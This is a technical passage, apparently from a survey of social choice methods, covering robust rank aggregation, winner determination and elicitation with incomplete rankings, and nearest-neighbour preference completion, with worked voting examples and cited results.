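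Liu and Moitra's algorithm is designed for this harder case. It runs in polynomial time and estimates each alternative's position in the true ranking while limiting the influence of outliers. The error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true positions. For ε below 0.1, this error is, with high probability, at most proportional to ε log(1/ε)/(1 − φ). This bound does not grow with the number of alternatives and is close to the best possible.

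Liu and Moitra describe the result as a partial answer to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Some source can still gain by lying, but a coalition of up to a tenth of the sources can't move the ranking far. The guarantee holds only if the honest sources follow a Mallows model and the number of sources is at least (m/ε)² times some logarithmic factors. With ten alternatives (m = 10) and a tenth of the sources corrupt (ε = 0.1), that is more than 10,000 sources, so the guarantee doesn't cover small panels.

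### When sources differ in values

Suppose 100 neighbours rank four uses for an empty plot. Sixty rank them A B C D and forty rank them D C B A. Under the Mallows model with p = 0.6, the probability that A B C D is the true ranking is 99.9%. The model counts every comparison made by the forty as a mistake, but they may simply want something else. With more neighbours in the same proportions, the probability rises further, although the neighbours are just as divided.

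The model fits these rankings poorly. If A B C D were the true ranking, only about 1% of sources would give the exact opposite ranking, but 40% do. This does not prove that the sources disagree about values, because forty engineers using the same wrong formula could produce the same pattern. Berker and colleagues warn that assuming a true ranking may be fundamentally flawed where people have legitimate differences of opinion, such as in AI alignment.

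One response is to fit two or more Mallows models, each with its own central ranking. This would describe the neighbours much better, as a group of sixty and a group of forty. But it doesn't settle what they should do with the plot, because probability theory can't determine how much the larger group should give up for the smaller one. Methods that protect against corruption raise a related problem. Forty people would be too many for Liu and Moitra's method to guard against, but eight people with honest but unusual values might look just like eight cheats, and the method would limit their influence in the same way.

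Even if there is no truth to estimate, Kemeny's ranking still has the fewest disagreements with the sources. That may be a good reason to choose it, but it depends on a view of what makes a compromise fair, and supporters of Borda's rule or maximin can argue from their own views of fairness. Conitzer and Sandholm's results don't count against maximin or Bucklin in this setting, since a rule for settling conflicts does not need to be an estimator.

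The statistics remain useful when the sources are a sample from a larger population. If 60% of a city's residents prefer a playground to a car park, a random sample of thirteen will have a majority for the playground about 77.1% of the time, by the same calculation as in the jury theorem. Once someone has picked a voting rule, the sample's result here estimates what the whole city would choose under that rule, and a larger sample gives a better estimate.

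## Choosing a winner when judgements are missing

A group often has to choose before every source has compared every pair of alternatives. If thirteen annotators each compare every pair, four chatbot answers require 78 comparisons and twenty require 2,470. The available comparisons may still be enough to identify the winner, or at least to rule out a bad choice.

### Possible and necessary winners

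Suppose one source has the ranking A B C and another has B C A. A third has said only that it prefers A to C, so its full ranking could be A C B, A B C or B A C. These are the three completions of its answer, and each leads to different Borda scores for the group:

| Third source's ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| A B C | **4** | **4** | 1 |
| B A C | 3 | **5** | 1 |

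A possible winner wins under at least one completion, and a necessary winner wins under all of them. Here A and B are possible winners, C is not, and there is no necessary winner. Asking the third source to compare A with B is enough to choose a winner. If it prefers B, its ranking must be B A C and B wins. If it prefers A, A wins or ties for first place wherever the source puts B. Xia and Conitzer point out that a collector can stop asking questions once there is a necessary winner.

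Checking every completion soon becomes impossible. If a hundred sources each leave one pair undecided, there are 2¹⁰⁰ completions (about 1.3 × 10³⁰). Xia and Conitzer worked out which rules allow a faster method. In this table, "easy" means that there is a method whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of sources and alternatives. No such method is known for the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems.

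| Rule | Finding possible winners | Finding necessary winners |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy |
| Borda and most other scoring rules | NP-complete | easy |
| Maximin | NP-complete | easy |
| Bucklin (simplified form) | NP-complete | easy |
| Copeland, ranked pairs | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Necessary winners are easier to find than possible winners under Borda, maximin and Bucklin because one can test an alternative against one rival at a time. To check whether x is a necessary winner, one completes the rankings in the way that most favours a particular rival over x, and repeats this for each rival. If none of them can overtake x, then x wins in every completion. To show that x is a possible winner, one needs a single completion in which x beats all its rivals. Moving one rival down a ranking moves another up, so the rivals can't all have their worst result together.

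Finding possible winners can become hard when very little information is missing. *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard* (Dey and Misra, 2016) shows that under Borda, maximin and Bucklin the problem is easy if each source leaves at most one pair undecided, but NP-complete if sources may leave two. For 2-approval and similar rules, it becomes hard at four pairs. These results apply when the number of alternatives can grow without limit. When that number is fixed, both problems are easy for all of these rules.

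### Minimax regret

Knowing the possible winners narrows the choice but doesn't determine which one to choose. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) proposes choosing the alternative whose maximum regret is smallest. The regret of choosing x is the winner's score minus x's score once the full rankings are known. The maximum regret of x is its largest regret across all possible completions of the rankings.

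In the three-source example, the regrets are:

| Third source's ranking | Choosing A | Choosing B | Choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A B C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B A C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Largest regret | 2 | **1** | 4 |

Minimax regret therefore picks B. A and B each win outright in one completion and tie in another, but B falls at most one point short of the winning score, while A can fall two points short.

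For Borda, one can calculate the largest regret without listing the completions. Suppose the group chooses x and an imaginary opponent fills in the gaps to make y look as much better as possible. Each source can be treated separately, because Borda scores are sums. With m alternatives, a source adds the following amount to y's lead over x:

- If the source is known to prefer x to y, it adds −(1 + the number of alternatives known to lie between them).
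- Otherwise, it adds m − 1 − (the number known to be above y) − (the number known to be below x).

In the second case, the opponent puts y above x and places every alternative it can between them. For x = A and y = B in the example, the source with A B C adds −1 and the source with B C A adds 2. The third source adds 3 − 1 − 0 − 1 = 1, because C is known to be below A. The total is 2, which matches the table. The largest regret for x is the largest total over every y, or zero if all the totals are negative.

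Maximin is more complicated because x's score comes from its weakest contest, and the completion affects which contest that is. Lu and Boutilier try each rival z in turn as x's opponent in that contest. On ballots that don't already put x above y, they move y as high and x as low as the known comparisons allow. On ballots that do, they move any completely free alternative below y, where it can't take a vote from y. The exception is z, which they put above x. This takes a vote from x and at most one from y. The largest gap over all choices of z is y's greatest possible lead over x.

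For Bucklin, Lu and Boutilier use the simplified form, which scores each alternative by the round in which it reaches a majority. They check whether some completion gives y a majority by an early round while x still lacks one in a later round. On some ballots that rank x above y, the free alternatives can go above x to delay it or below y to keep y high, but there are too few to do both. They count how many of these ballots are needed for each purpose and check whether there are enough for both.

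All three calculations are easy in the sense used above, but the regrets are in different units: points for Borda, votes for maximin and rounds for Bucklin. An alternative has a largest regret of zero exactly when it wins or ties for first place under every completion. Computing minimax regret is therefore at least as hard as finding necessary winners, which makes it hard for Copeland and ranked pairs.

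Minimax regret can also pick an alternative that has no chance of winning. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2020) gives an example with five alternatives and a scoring rule that gives 3 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for each place in between. Four sources each name only their top two, in order: B A, C A, D A and E A. A always finishes with 4 points. The other four alternatives share 20 points, so at least one gets 5 or more and beats A. Minimax regret still picks A because its largest regret is 2, while any of the others could finish with 3 points when another gets 6, a regret of 3.

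Lu and Boutilier don't see this as a problem. If points measure how satisfied the sources are, A is a sensible, safe choice. But if a constitution says that the alternative with the most points wins, it would be hard to defend electing one that certainly doesn't have the most. Another objection is that minimax regret gives an unlikely completion as much weight as a likely one. A collector who can predict the missing answers from those of similar sources may do better by considering how probable each completion is.

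### Asking the most useful questions

The collector can also use minimax regret to choose the next question. In Lu and Boutilier's method, the collector takes the alternative x with the smallest worst-case regret so far, and the rival y responsible for that regret. The collector then finds the source and question that could most reduce y's lead over x. If that source hasn't compared x with y, the collector asks for that comparison. Otherwise, the collector asks about alternatives that might lie between the two. The collector can stop when the regret is zero or small enough to accept.

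They tested this for Borda on two sets of real rankings, using the rankings to answer the questions. One set contains 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other comes from the 2002 Irish election in Dublin North, where voters ranked up to twelve candidates. The table shows how many comparisons each source had to make, on average, before the winner was certain:

| Method | Sushi | Dublin North |
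|---|---|---|
| Lu and Boutilier's method | **11.82** | **18.57** |
| Random questions | 20.63 | 31.22 |
| Questions that reveal the most about the ranking | 20.64 | 31.82 |
| Finding every full ranking | 25 | 33 |

The method saved 53% of the comparisons needed for full rankings in the sushi data and 44% in Dublin North. Choosing the questions that revealed most about each ranking was no better than choosing at random, because much of a source's ranking does not affect who wins. The savings were smaller when the collector instead asked sources for their next favourite. In the sushi data, the method needed 3.40 questions of this kind per source, compared with 4.18 when everyone answered in rounds.

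A collector who accepts some risk can stop much earlier. In Dublin North, 5.82 comparisons per voter reduced the largest regret to 18% of its initial value, while the same reduction took 24.03 comparisons per voter with random questions.

These savings may not carry over fully to real use. The Dublin test used only the 3,662 voters, about 8% of the total, who had ranked all twelve candidates, and they may have had clearer opinions than the rest. The simulated sources also never made mistakes or had to wait. Real people might have to wait between questions, because each question depends on everyone's earlier answers, and Lu and Boutilier acknowledge that asking questions in batches would be more convenient. They tested the method for Borda and report similar results for other scoring rules, but give no figures for maximin or Bucklin.

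### Weighting each source's comparisons

Completing a source's ranking makes little sense if the source has no further preferences. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, give the example of someone who prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends. This person may have no preference between the New York Times app and Gmail, because the two serve different purposes.

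Some rules use only the comparisons that each source submits. Each comparison has a weight, which may depend on how many comparisons its source made, and the rule chooses the ranking or winner that agrees with comparisons of the greatest total weight. When every source submits a full ranking, the weights are all equal, so the chosen ranking is Kemeny's and the chosen winner is Borda's.

When answers are incomplete, the weights given to comparisons matter a great deal. Suppose one grader ranks three of twenty essays, giving 3 comparisons, and another ranks all twenty, giving 190. If every comparison counts the same, the second grader has about 63 times as much influence overall. If each grader instead has a total weight of 1, split equally among their comparisons, the two have the same influence, but each of the first grader's comparisons counts about 63 times as much as each of the second's.

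Terzopoulou and Endriss show that each option follows from a reasonable principle. Suppose some sources compare x with y, and nobody compares either of them with anything else. Under a weak form of majority rule, the one that more sources prefer should come out ahead. Among weighting rules, only constant weights guarantee this. Now suppose several sources each compare a different pair, and their comparisons don't contradict each other. Under the competing principle, the result shouldn't change if each source instead submits the whole group's comparisons. Only dividing each source's weight equally among its comparisons guarantees this.

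No weighting rule satisfies both principles. Suppose P prefers x to y, Q prefers y to x, and R prefers s to t, so x and y tie. Q and R then agree to both submit "y over x" and "s over t". With constant weights, y now beats x by 2 to 1, but with divided weights, Q and R each give y half a vote, so x and y still tie.

The better result depends on whether R really prefers y to x, which the ballots don't show. If it does, two of the three sources favour y and there is no good reason to declare a tie. If R agreed only in exchange for Q's support on s and t, constant weights reward vote trading. Constant weights also seem more suitable when sources are estimating a truth and make independent errors, because each extra comparison is extra evidence. Dividing the weight is more attractive when the sources are people with an equal claim to influence the decision.

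### Borda's rule for rankings that stop early

Many sources rank their favourites and then stop. If a source ranks k of the m alternatives, Borda's rule gives the ranked ones m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to m − k points. It is less obvious what the others should get. Terzopoulou and Endriss compare three versions that assume the unranked alternatives are worse than the ranked ones:

- Pessimistic Borda gives each unranked alternative 0 points, as if it were last.
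- Optimistic Borda gives each m − k − 1 points, as if it came just after the ranked ones.
- Averaged Borda gives each (m − k − 1)/2 points, the average for the places that remain.

Another rule, shortsighted Borda, gives an alternative one point for each alternative that a source explicitly ranks below it. The rule results from constant weights when each source ranks only some of the alternatives, and it treats the unranked ones as not compared with anything.

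Suppose three sources submit the lists A B, B, and C D A B. The versions give these scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4 | **5** | 3 | 2 |
| Optimistic | **6** | 5 | **6** | 5 |
| Averaged | **5** | **5** | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Shortsighted | 2 | 0 | **3** | 2 |

The four versions produce four different results from the same three lists. Much of the disagreement comes from the source that listed only B. Its list gives B a lead over every other alternative of 3 points under the pessimistic version, 2 under the averaged version, 1 under the optimistic version and none under the shortsighted one.

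The pessimistic version therefore rewards sources for leaving alternatives unranked. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example in which four of nine sources list only A and the other five submit full rankings with A last. A gets 12 points and B, C and D get 10 each, so A wins even though it is the Condorcet loser. Under the averaged version, each short list also gives B, C and D 1 point each, so each of them beats A by 14 to 12. The optimistic version creates the opposite incentive, because a source must rank nearly all the alternatives to give its favourite the full lead over the weakest ones.

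Averaged Borda has the strongest theoretical support of the three. It is equivalent to adding up an alternative's margins, counting two unranked alternatives as tied. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that it is the only version in which all alternatives tie whenever every head-to-head contest is tied, the condition Young used to single out Borda for complete rankings. It seems the best default when a source stopped ranking out of tiredness and its list does contain its favourites.

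### How accurate short lists are

A collector can also ask everyone for the same number of favourites and use these lists to approximate the result that full rankings would give. Ayadi and colleagues tested this for averaged Borda and for a version of maximin in which a listed alternative beats an unlisted one and two unlisted ones are not compared. They drew 1,000 profiles of seven alternatives from a Mallows model for each setting. This table shows how often the short lists gave a different winner from the full rankings, first with 100 sources and then with 500:

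| φ | Borda, top 1 | Borda, top 2 | Maximin, top 1 | Maximin, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.8% / 0% | 4.9% / 0% | 9.2% / 0% | 3.2% / 0% |
| 0.8 | 23.0% / 3.7% | 14.7% / 1.4% | 21.3% / 4.5% | 12.8% / 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 41.2% / 22.9% | 22.8% / 12.7% | 43.0% / 25.2% | 26.5% / 13.1% |
| 1 | 56.6% / 60.3% | 42.4% / 41.6% | 58.5% / 60.9% | 48.0% / 47.5% |

A lower φ means the sources agree more. At φ = 0.7, a source gets about a third of the pairs wrong on average, yet the first choices of 500 sources are enough to find the winner. At 0.9, asking 500 sources for a second choice almost halves the error rate. At 1, the rankings are random, and adding sources doesn't help because the full rankings are nearly tied however many there are.

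Small groups of voters need to rank more candidates. Ayadi and colleagues also drew samples from the complete Dublin North ballots. With 50 voters and the top three of twelve candidates, Borda and maximin each missed the true winner about a quarter of the time. Nauru's rule, which uses weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, missed it only 8% of the time. They attribute this to the rule's similarity to plurality, which needs only first choices. That similarity makes the rule easier to approximate, but it isn't a reason to prefer the rule's winner.

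An error is less serious if the wrong winner is nearly as good as the right one. But in the worst case, with seven alternatives and top-two lists, the true Borda winner can have 2.9 times as many points as the alternative chosen by the pessimistic version. Under maximin, the true winner's score can be at least five times that of the chosen alternative. Ayadi and colleagues found that such cases were rare in both simulated and real data.

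The collector can ask each source to rank a few randomly chosen alternatives instead of listing its favourites. Bentert and Skowron show that two alternatives per source are enough to estimate Borda scores without bias, since a Borda score measures how often an alternative beats a random rival. In their simulations with 50 alternatives, asking a few hundred sources to compare one random pair each was usually enough to choose an alternative with nearly the highest Borda score. Lists of favourites did much worse when sources and alternatives were spread along a line, probably because an alternative in the middle can be acceptable to nearly every source but among the top few for only a small share of them.

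Maximin needed about a thousand sources, each ranking eight random alternatives. Fifty alternatives form 1,225 pairs, and maximin needs a reasonable estimate for every pair that might be an alternative's weakest contest. If a thousand sources compare one random pair each, the average pair gets less than one answer, but each alternative appears in about 40 answers. Borda can work with that many because it averages over all of an alternative's rivals. If each source ranks eight alternatives instead, it provides 28 comparisons, and the average pair gets about 23 answers.

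### How the choice of pairs decides a Borda winner

Random pairs give unbiased Borda scores only if every pair is equally likely. Suppose many annotators hold the thirteen rankings in the same proportions, and the collector shows pairs that include D only w times as often as other pairs. If the collector simply adds up each alternative's wins, the expected totals are proportional to these scores:

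| w | A: 12 + 6w | B: 13 + 10w | C: 14 + 7w | D: 16w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | **23** | 21 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 15 | **18** | 17.5 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 14 | **16.3** | **16.3** | 5.3 |
| 1/4 | 13.5 | 15.5 | **15.75** | 4 |

B's advantage over C comes from its 10–3 win against D, so this advantage shrinks as that contest becomes rarer. B and C tie when 13 + 10w = 14 + 7w, or w = 1/3. Below that, C wins, even though no annotator has changed their mind. The collector could cause this accidentally, for example by adding D to the list after most of the annotators had finished.

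To correct this, the collector has to divide an alternative's wins against each rival by the number of answers for that pair, then give every rival equal weight. With enough answers, this restores the original scores of 23 and 21. Dividing each alternative's total wins by the number of times it appeared doesn't solve the problem, because B and C appear equally often and C still comes out ahead of B when w is below 1/3.

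Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on the list of alternatives. Setting D's weight w to 0 is the same as removing D, and raising it to 2 affects the contest between B and C in the same way as adding an exact copy of D. Anyone using Borda must therefore decide which rivals an alternative ought to do well against, and if they sample pairs unevenly, they make that decision by accident. Developers face the same issue when they choose which pairs of answers to use for training a reward model.

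Maximin doesn't have this problem if the collector knows the share of sources that prefer each alternative in each pair. C's smallest share is 7/13, and no rival's smallest share is above 6/13. These shares don't depend on how often each pair comes up, so C always wins.

However, the shares are only estimates when there are few answers, and maximin's result can then depend on a single poorly sampled pair. Suppose all thirteen sources have compared every pair except A and C, which only three of them, chosen at random, have compared. There is a 44% chance that at most one of the three prefers C, in which case C's smallest share falls to 1/3 or less and A and B tie for first place. Borda is less sensitive to this missing data. Its winner changes only if all three sources agree, which happens 19% of the time. If all three prefer A, however, A wins despite being the Condorcet loser.

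This problem is worse for maximin when an alternative has many rivals, because the smallest of many uncertain estimates is usually too low. If 60% of a population prefers x to each of 49 rivals, and 23 people judge each pair, x will usually get fewer than 40% of the answers in at least one contest. An alternative with few measured contests has fewer chances of such a low result, so maximin may favour it just because the collector has tested it less.

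### Judgements that are missing for a reason

Dividing by the number of answers works when the collector decides which comparisons to leave out, but it can give badly wrong results when the sources decide. Terzopoulou and Endriss think it safe to assume that a voter with too many options will leave the least preferred ones unranked. An unpopular alternative will then have few comparisons, mostly from people who like it.

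Suppose the seven sources that put A last in the thirteen-source profile rank only B, C and D. The remaining comparisons involving A all come from the other six sources, which rank it first, so A wins every contest, although it loses them all when every source gives a full ranking. A then wins under both Borda and maximin if the collector uses the shares of available answers. Treating A as last on the seven incomplete lists would restore the original pairwise table. Bucklin still elects D, because it uses only each source's top two choices here.

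Ranking an option last because annotators left it out can also be a mistake. If A is a chatbot answer that the seven annotators never saw, their missing rankings are not evidence about its quality, and treating it as last would put it at a disadvantage only because it is new. The six who saw it all thought it was the best, but their opinion may not be typical if they chose to read it because the topic interested them. The submitted rankings are the same in all of these cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

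Minimax regret has the same problem. If the collector allows the seven sources to place A anywhere, the largest regret under Borda is 5 points for choosing A and 23 for choosing B, which occurs when all seven put A first. Minimax regret therefore picks A, even if the seven left it out because they disliked it. It would pick B if the collector specified that unranked alternatives come below the ranked ones, since the rankings would then be complete. Predicting the missing comparisons from other sources is also risky, because every source that has judged A likes it.

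It is better to record why an answer is missing. A ballot can let people mark an alternative as "not seen" or "seen, but not among my favourites". A collector can also choose the pairs at random and ask sources to answer all of them. If the rankings are already in, the collector can ask a few of the seven sources to compare A with B. Even three answers would help, because if the seven were roughly evenly split between A and B, the three would be unlikely to all prefer B.

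## Predicting one source's missing preferences from other sources

A film recommendation service must guess how a customer would rank films they have not seen, a task researchers call preference completion. Unlike a group's choice, the prediction is right only if it matches the customer's own view.

Most methods first look for sources whose known preferences resemble those of the target, the source with missing preferences, and then combine those sources' rankings with a voting rule.

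Suppose a fourteenth source joins the thirteen. It prefers D to both B and C, and prefers both B and C to A, but has never compared B with C. Its full ranking must therefore be D B C A or D C B A.

### Finding similar sources

The usual measure of similarity is the Kendall tau distance. If two sources have not compared all the same pairs, their distance is the number of pairs on which they disagree divided by the number of pairs both have compared. The k sources with the smallest distances are the target's k nearest neighbours.

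The new source has stated five comparisons, so its distances to the thirteen are as follows:

| Number of sources | Ranking | Stated pairs ordered differently | Distance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B D C A | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | B over C |
| 2 | C D B A | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | C over B |
| 1 | A D C B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | C over B |
| 4 | A C B D | 5 of 5 | 1 | C over B |
| 1 | A B C D | 5 of 5 | 1 | B over C |

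The neighbours prefer B to C by 5 to 2 when k = 7, but prefer C by 7 to 6 when k = 13. Five of the six extra sources disagree with every preference the target has stated, so their preference between B and C is probably a poor guide. A very small k is also a problem, because with k = 1 the prediction depends on which of the seven nearest sources the collector happens to pick.

*Nonparametric Preference Completion* (Katz-Samuels and Scott, 2018) proves that this approach works when rankings contain no noise. In the paper's model, every source and alternative has a hidden position, and how much a source likes an alternative depends smoothly on the two positions. Each source may express its liking on its own scale. For example, a news site might treat reading time as a sign of interest. A slow reader spends longer on every article than a fast reader, but the two may still rank the articles the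 same way.

To predict a source's missing preference between two alternatives, the method considers only sources that have rated both and have rated enough other alternatives in common with the target source. It sorts these sources by how often they agree with the target, lets the top k vote on the missing pair, and tosses a coin if they tie. Excluding pairs that a source likes almost equally, the chance that the method makes any mistake approaches zero as the number of sources grows.

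The guarantee requires sources in different positions to disagree about a reasonable share of pairs, since otherwise agreement would not show that two sources are close. It also requires sources to see a real difference between most alternatives. If one source scores three films 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 and another scores them 5.03, 5.02 and 5.01, the two have nearly identical tastes but disagree on every pair.

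Prediction also requires enough ratings. A neighbour can vote on a pair only if it has rated both alternatives, so if each source has rated a random 10% of films, only 1% of sources can vote on any given pair. As the number of sources grows, each can rate a smaller share of films, but that share must fall more slowly than one over the square root of the number of sources.

Katz-Samuels and Scott tested their method on ratings of 2,000 popular films by Netflix users. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.31, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.32 when they gave more weight to neighbours who agreed more with the target. Two more complex methods that fit hidden features for all users and films together reached 0.33, so neighbour methods are only slightly less accurate, and they are easier to explain. Methods that use only the order of the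 ratings were unaffected when the researchers gave each user a different rating scale, but the correlation for a rival neighbour method that uses the ratings themselves fell from 0.33 to 0.18.

### Why more data does not help when rankings are noisy

People do not always give the same answer twice. In *Near-Neighbor Methods in Random Preference Completion*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) keep the idea of hidden positions but assume that sources rank alternatives at random according to the Plackett–Luce model. In this model, each source has a positive weight for each alternative. It picks its first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks its second from the remaining alternatives in the same way, and so on. If x, y and z have weights 3, 2 and 1, the ranking x y z has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. Each source has its own weights, whereas under Mallows noise all sources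 make errors around one true ranking.

Liu and colleagues give each alternative the weight e⁻ᵈ, where d is its distance from the source. The chance that a source prefers x to y is the weight of x divided by the sum of the two weights, so the source is more likely to prefer the closer alternative.

For example, suppose positions lie on a line from −1 to 1, with x at −0.5 and y at 1. A source at 0 is closer to x and prefers it 62% of the time. The table shows how often other sources would disagree with this one:

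| Position of the other source | Chance of preferring x | Chance of disagreeing with the source at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 47% |
| −0.5 or further left | 82% | 42% |
| 1 | 18% | 58% |

The source at 0 disagrees more often with a source in the same position than with one further left. Two sources in the same position each give the less likely answer 38% of the time, usually on different occasions. The source further left gives the likelier answer more reliably, so it matches the source at 0 more often. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy is to always guess heads, which is wrong 40% of the time. Guessing heads at random 60% of the time would be wrong 48% of the time.

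Liu and colleagues prove that this also happens when there are many alternatives. If sources and alternatives are spread evenly along the line, then for any source above 0.5, such as one at 0.6, the expected Kendall tau distance is smallest to a source at 1, the end of the line. For sources below −0.5, it is smallest to a source at −1. These two groups make up half of all sources.

More data cannot correct the error. Adding alternatives brings the measured distances closer to their expected values, but these are smallest for the wrong sources. Adding sources puts more candidates near the ends of the line. Liu and colleagues show that even if every source ranks every alternative, and the numbers of sources and alternatives grow without limit, nearly every source in this half of the population gets neighbours that all stay at least a fixed distance away from it, provided k is small compared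 with the number of sources.

The wrong neighbours can give wrong predictions. Suppose the source at 0.6 has not compared the alternatives at 0.5 and 0.9. It would prefer the first alternative 55% of the time, but neighbours from the end of the line prefer the second alternative 60% of the time, so a large group of them will almost certainly vote for the second.

Katz-Samuels and Scott's guarantee avoids this problem because, without noise, two sources in the same position always give the same ranking, so their distance is 0 and no other source can be closer. Liu and colleagues' model is quite noisy: a source at one end of the line prefers an alternative right beside it to one in the middle only 73% of the time. Real people fall somewhere between these two cases, and the problem is probably smaller for those with firmer opinions. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Non-Parametric Learning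 to Rank* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), likewise cautions that a particular recommender may perform badly for reasons other than poor neighbours, and advises checking first whether the model fits the data.

### Comparing two sources through everyone else

Liu and colleagues fix the problem by comparing two sources indirectly. If two sources have the same position, they should be about equally far from any third source, even if their own rankings often disagree. The method therefore works as follows:

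1. Compute the Kendall tau distance between every pair of sources.
2. To compare sources i and j, take every other source t and find the difference between the distance from i to t and the distance from j to t.
3. Average the sizes of these differences, and choose the k sources with the smallest averages.

Liu and colleagues call the third sources anchors. In the earlier example, the source at 0 disagrees 42% of the time with an anchor at −0.5, while another source at −0.5 disagrees with that anchor 30% of the time. The gap of 12 percentage points shows that the two sources are in different positions. Two sources at 0 would disagree with the anchor equally often, apart from sampling error.

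An anchor in the exact middle of the line is equally far from a source at 0.6 and one at −0.6, so it cannot distinguish them. Using all the other sources as anchors solves this, because anchors elsewhere on the line are closer to one of the two than to the other.

For positions on a line, Liu and colleagues prove that the neighbours found this way get arbitrarily close to the target as the data grows. But their proof requires a lot of data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the distance within which the neighbours must lie multiplies the number of alternatives required by 16, and halving the share of alternatives that each source has ranked multiplies it by 4. The anchor method also needs more computing than the direct method. It computes about 50 million distances, instead of about 10,000, to find the neighbours of one source among 10,000, although it can reuse them for other targets.

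In simulations, the anchor method found closer neighbours and made better predictions than the direct method. This remained true with positions in up to ten dimensions, although all the methods became less accurate. The anchor method also did better on Netflix ratings than both the direct method and a standard method that compares users' ratings.

The 2018 version also suggests looking for similar alternatives instead of similar sources. If two films have nearly the same position, each source is about equally likely to prefer either one, so the overall split is close to even. A collector can estimate this split from everyone who has seen both films, whereas a comparison of two customers may rest on only a few films that both have seen. An even split doesn't prove similarity, because two films at opposite ends of the line can also divide viewers evenly. But if a film is similar to one the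 target has already ranked, the collector can predict that the target will rank the two close together.

### Voting on the missing comparison

Once the collector has chosen neighbours, a voting rule has to turn their rankings into a prediction. If all thirteen sources are neighbours, the rules disagree about B and C:

| Rule | B | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on the pair | 6 | **7** | C |
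| Maximin (smallest support) | 6 | **7** | C |
| Bucklin (count in the third round) | 12 | **13** | C |
| Borda | **23** | 21 | B |
| Plurality | **5** | 2 | B |

If the collector uses only the seven nearest sources, all five rules pick B. In this example, the choice of neighbours therefore matters more than the choice of rule. The rules disagree about the group of thirteen mainly because it includes sources with nearly opposite views.

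Majority voting predicts a missing preference between B and C most directly, since it counts only how neighbours compare the two. It works less well when the target is missing several preferences, because the predictions may form a cycle, as they do if three neighbours hold the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B. It also gives no prediction if no neighbour has compared the two alternatives.

Borda always produces an order, and it can compare two alternatives that no neighbour has ranked against each other, using how each does against the rest. In the example, it favours B because five of the six neighbours who prefer B to C also place D between them. If rankings are noisy, this wider gap is reasonable evidence for B, since a source is less likely to reverse two alternatives by accident when they are far apart.

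However, B's lead over C comes entirely from its 10–3 win against D, and the target is already known to prefer D to B. Since the target disagrees with ten of its thirteen neighbours on that comparison, using their opinion of D to predict how it compares B with C is questionable. Plurality has a simpler weakness, which is that it leaves out how the six neighbours who rank A first compare B and C, and five of those six prefer C.

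Maximin is designed to find a winner, so it is best suited to recommending a single film. It is less reliable for predicting the order of two alternatives lower in the ranking, because either one's score may come from a contest with an unrelated third alternative. For B and C, it happens to give the same answer as the majority.

Bucklin uses each alternative's position in each neighbour's ranking, so the neighbours need to have ranked nearly everything. A customer's third-favourite film of the ten they have seen may be nowhere near the top of a catalogue of a thousand. Bucklin is more practical when there are a dozen candidates and each voter has ranked most of them. Even in the example, where every ranking is complete, B and C both reach a majority in the third round, so the simplified form of the rule ties them. The full form separates them by one source.

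### Keeping the answers a source has given

The collector needs to predict only the missing answers. Replacing the target's whole ranking with its neighbours' ranking would discard the target's own answers, which are the best evidence about it. For example, the thirteen neighbours' Borda ranking is B C A D, which puts D, the target's favourite, last.

Katz-Samuels and Scott's method fills only the gaps in the target's comparisons and leaves the stated answers alone. But because the completed set of comparisons may contain cycles, the method then turns it into a ranking with Copeland's rule, which counts wins, and this step can overrule a stated answer. Suppose the target has said only that it prefers A to B, and the neighbours' majorities fill in the other five comparisons:

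| Comparison | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A over B | The target |
| B over C, B over D | Neighbours |
| C over A, D over A | Neighbours |
| C over D | Neighbours |

B and C have two wins each, while A and D have one each. Copeland's rule therefore ranks B above A, although the target's stated preference was A over B.

One way to prevent this is to build the ranking from the top and never place an alternative before one that the target prefers to it. B can't come before A, so C comes first. A and D are then tied, and choosing A gives the ranking C A B D. The same restriction works with Borda or any other rule that gives scores, as long as the target's own answers don't contain a cycle.

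Katz-Samuels and Scott also prove a result that supports keeping stated answers. With enough sources and no noise, predicted rankings are correct, apart from near-ties, roughly when they agree with the observed answers and are the same for sources that are close together. If answers are noisy, though, a stated preference may be a slip that the source would not repeat. A collector can't tell from the neighbours' votes alone whether an unusual answer is a slip or reflects an unusual taste, and so should ask again when in doubt.

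### Weighting comparisons by certainty

In *Trustworthy Preference Completion in Social Choice*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2020) propose a method that accounts for how strong the evidence for each comparison is. It uses anchors to find neighbours, but also gives each source a trust value between 0 and 1 and divides the source's distance from the target by that value, so a less trusted source counts as further away and is less likely to become a neighbour. If the collector has no information about trust, every source gets a value of 1.

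For each pair of alternatives, the method counts how many rankings put the first above the second, how many put it below, and how many are undecided. It then calculates a certainty, which measures how much can be inferred from these counts about the true proportions.

The calculation is easiest to follow when nobody is undecided. Let x be the unknown share of sources that prefer the first alternative. Before any votes, every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the probability density is 1 everywhere. After r votes for the first alternative and s for the second, the density f(x) is proportional to xʳ(1 − x)ˢ. Certainty is half the total area between the new density and the old one:

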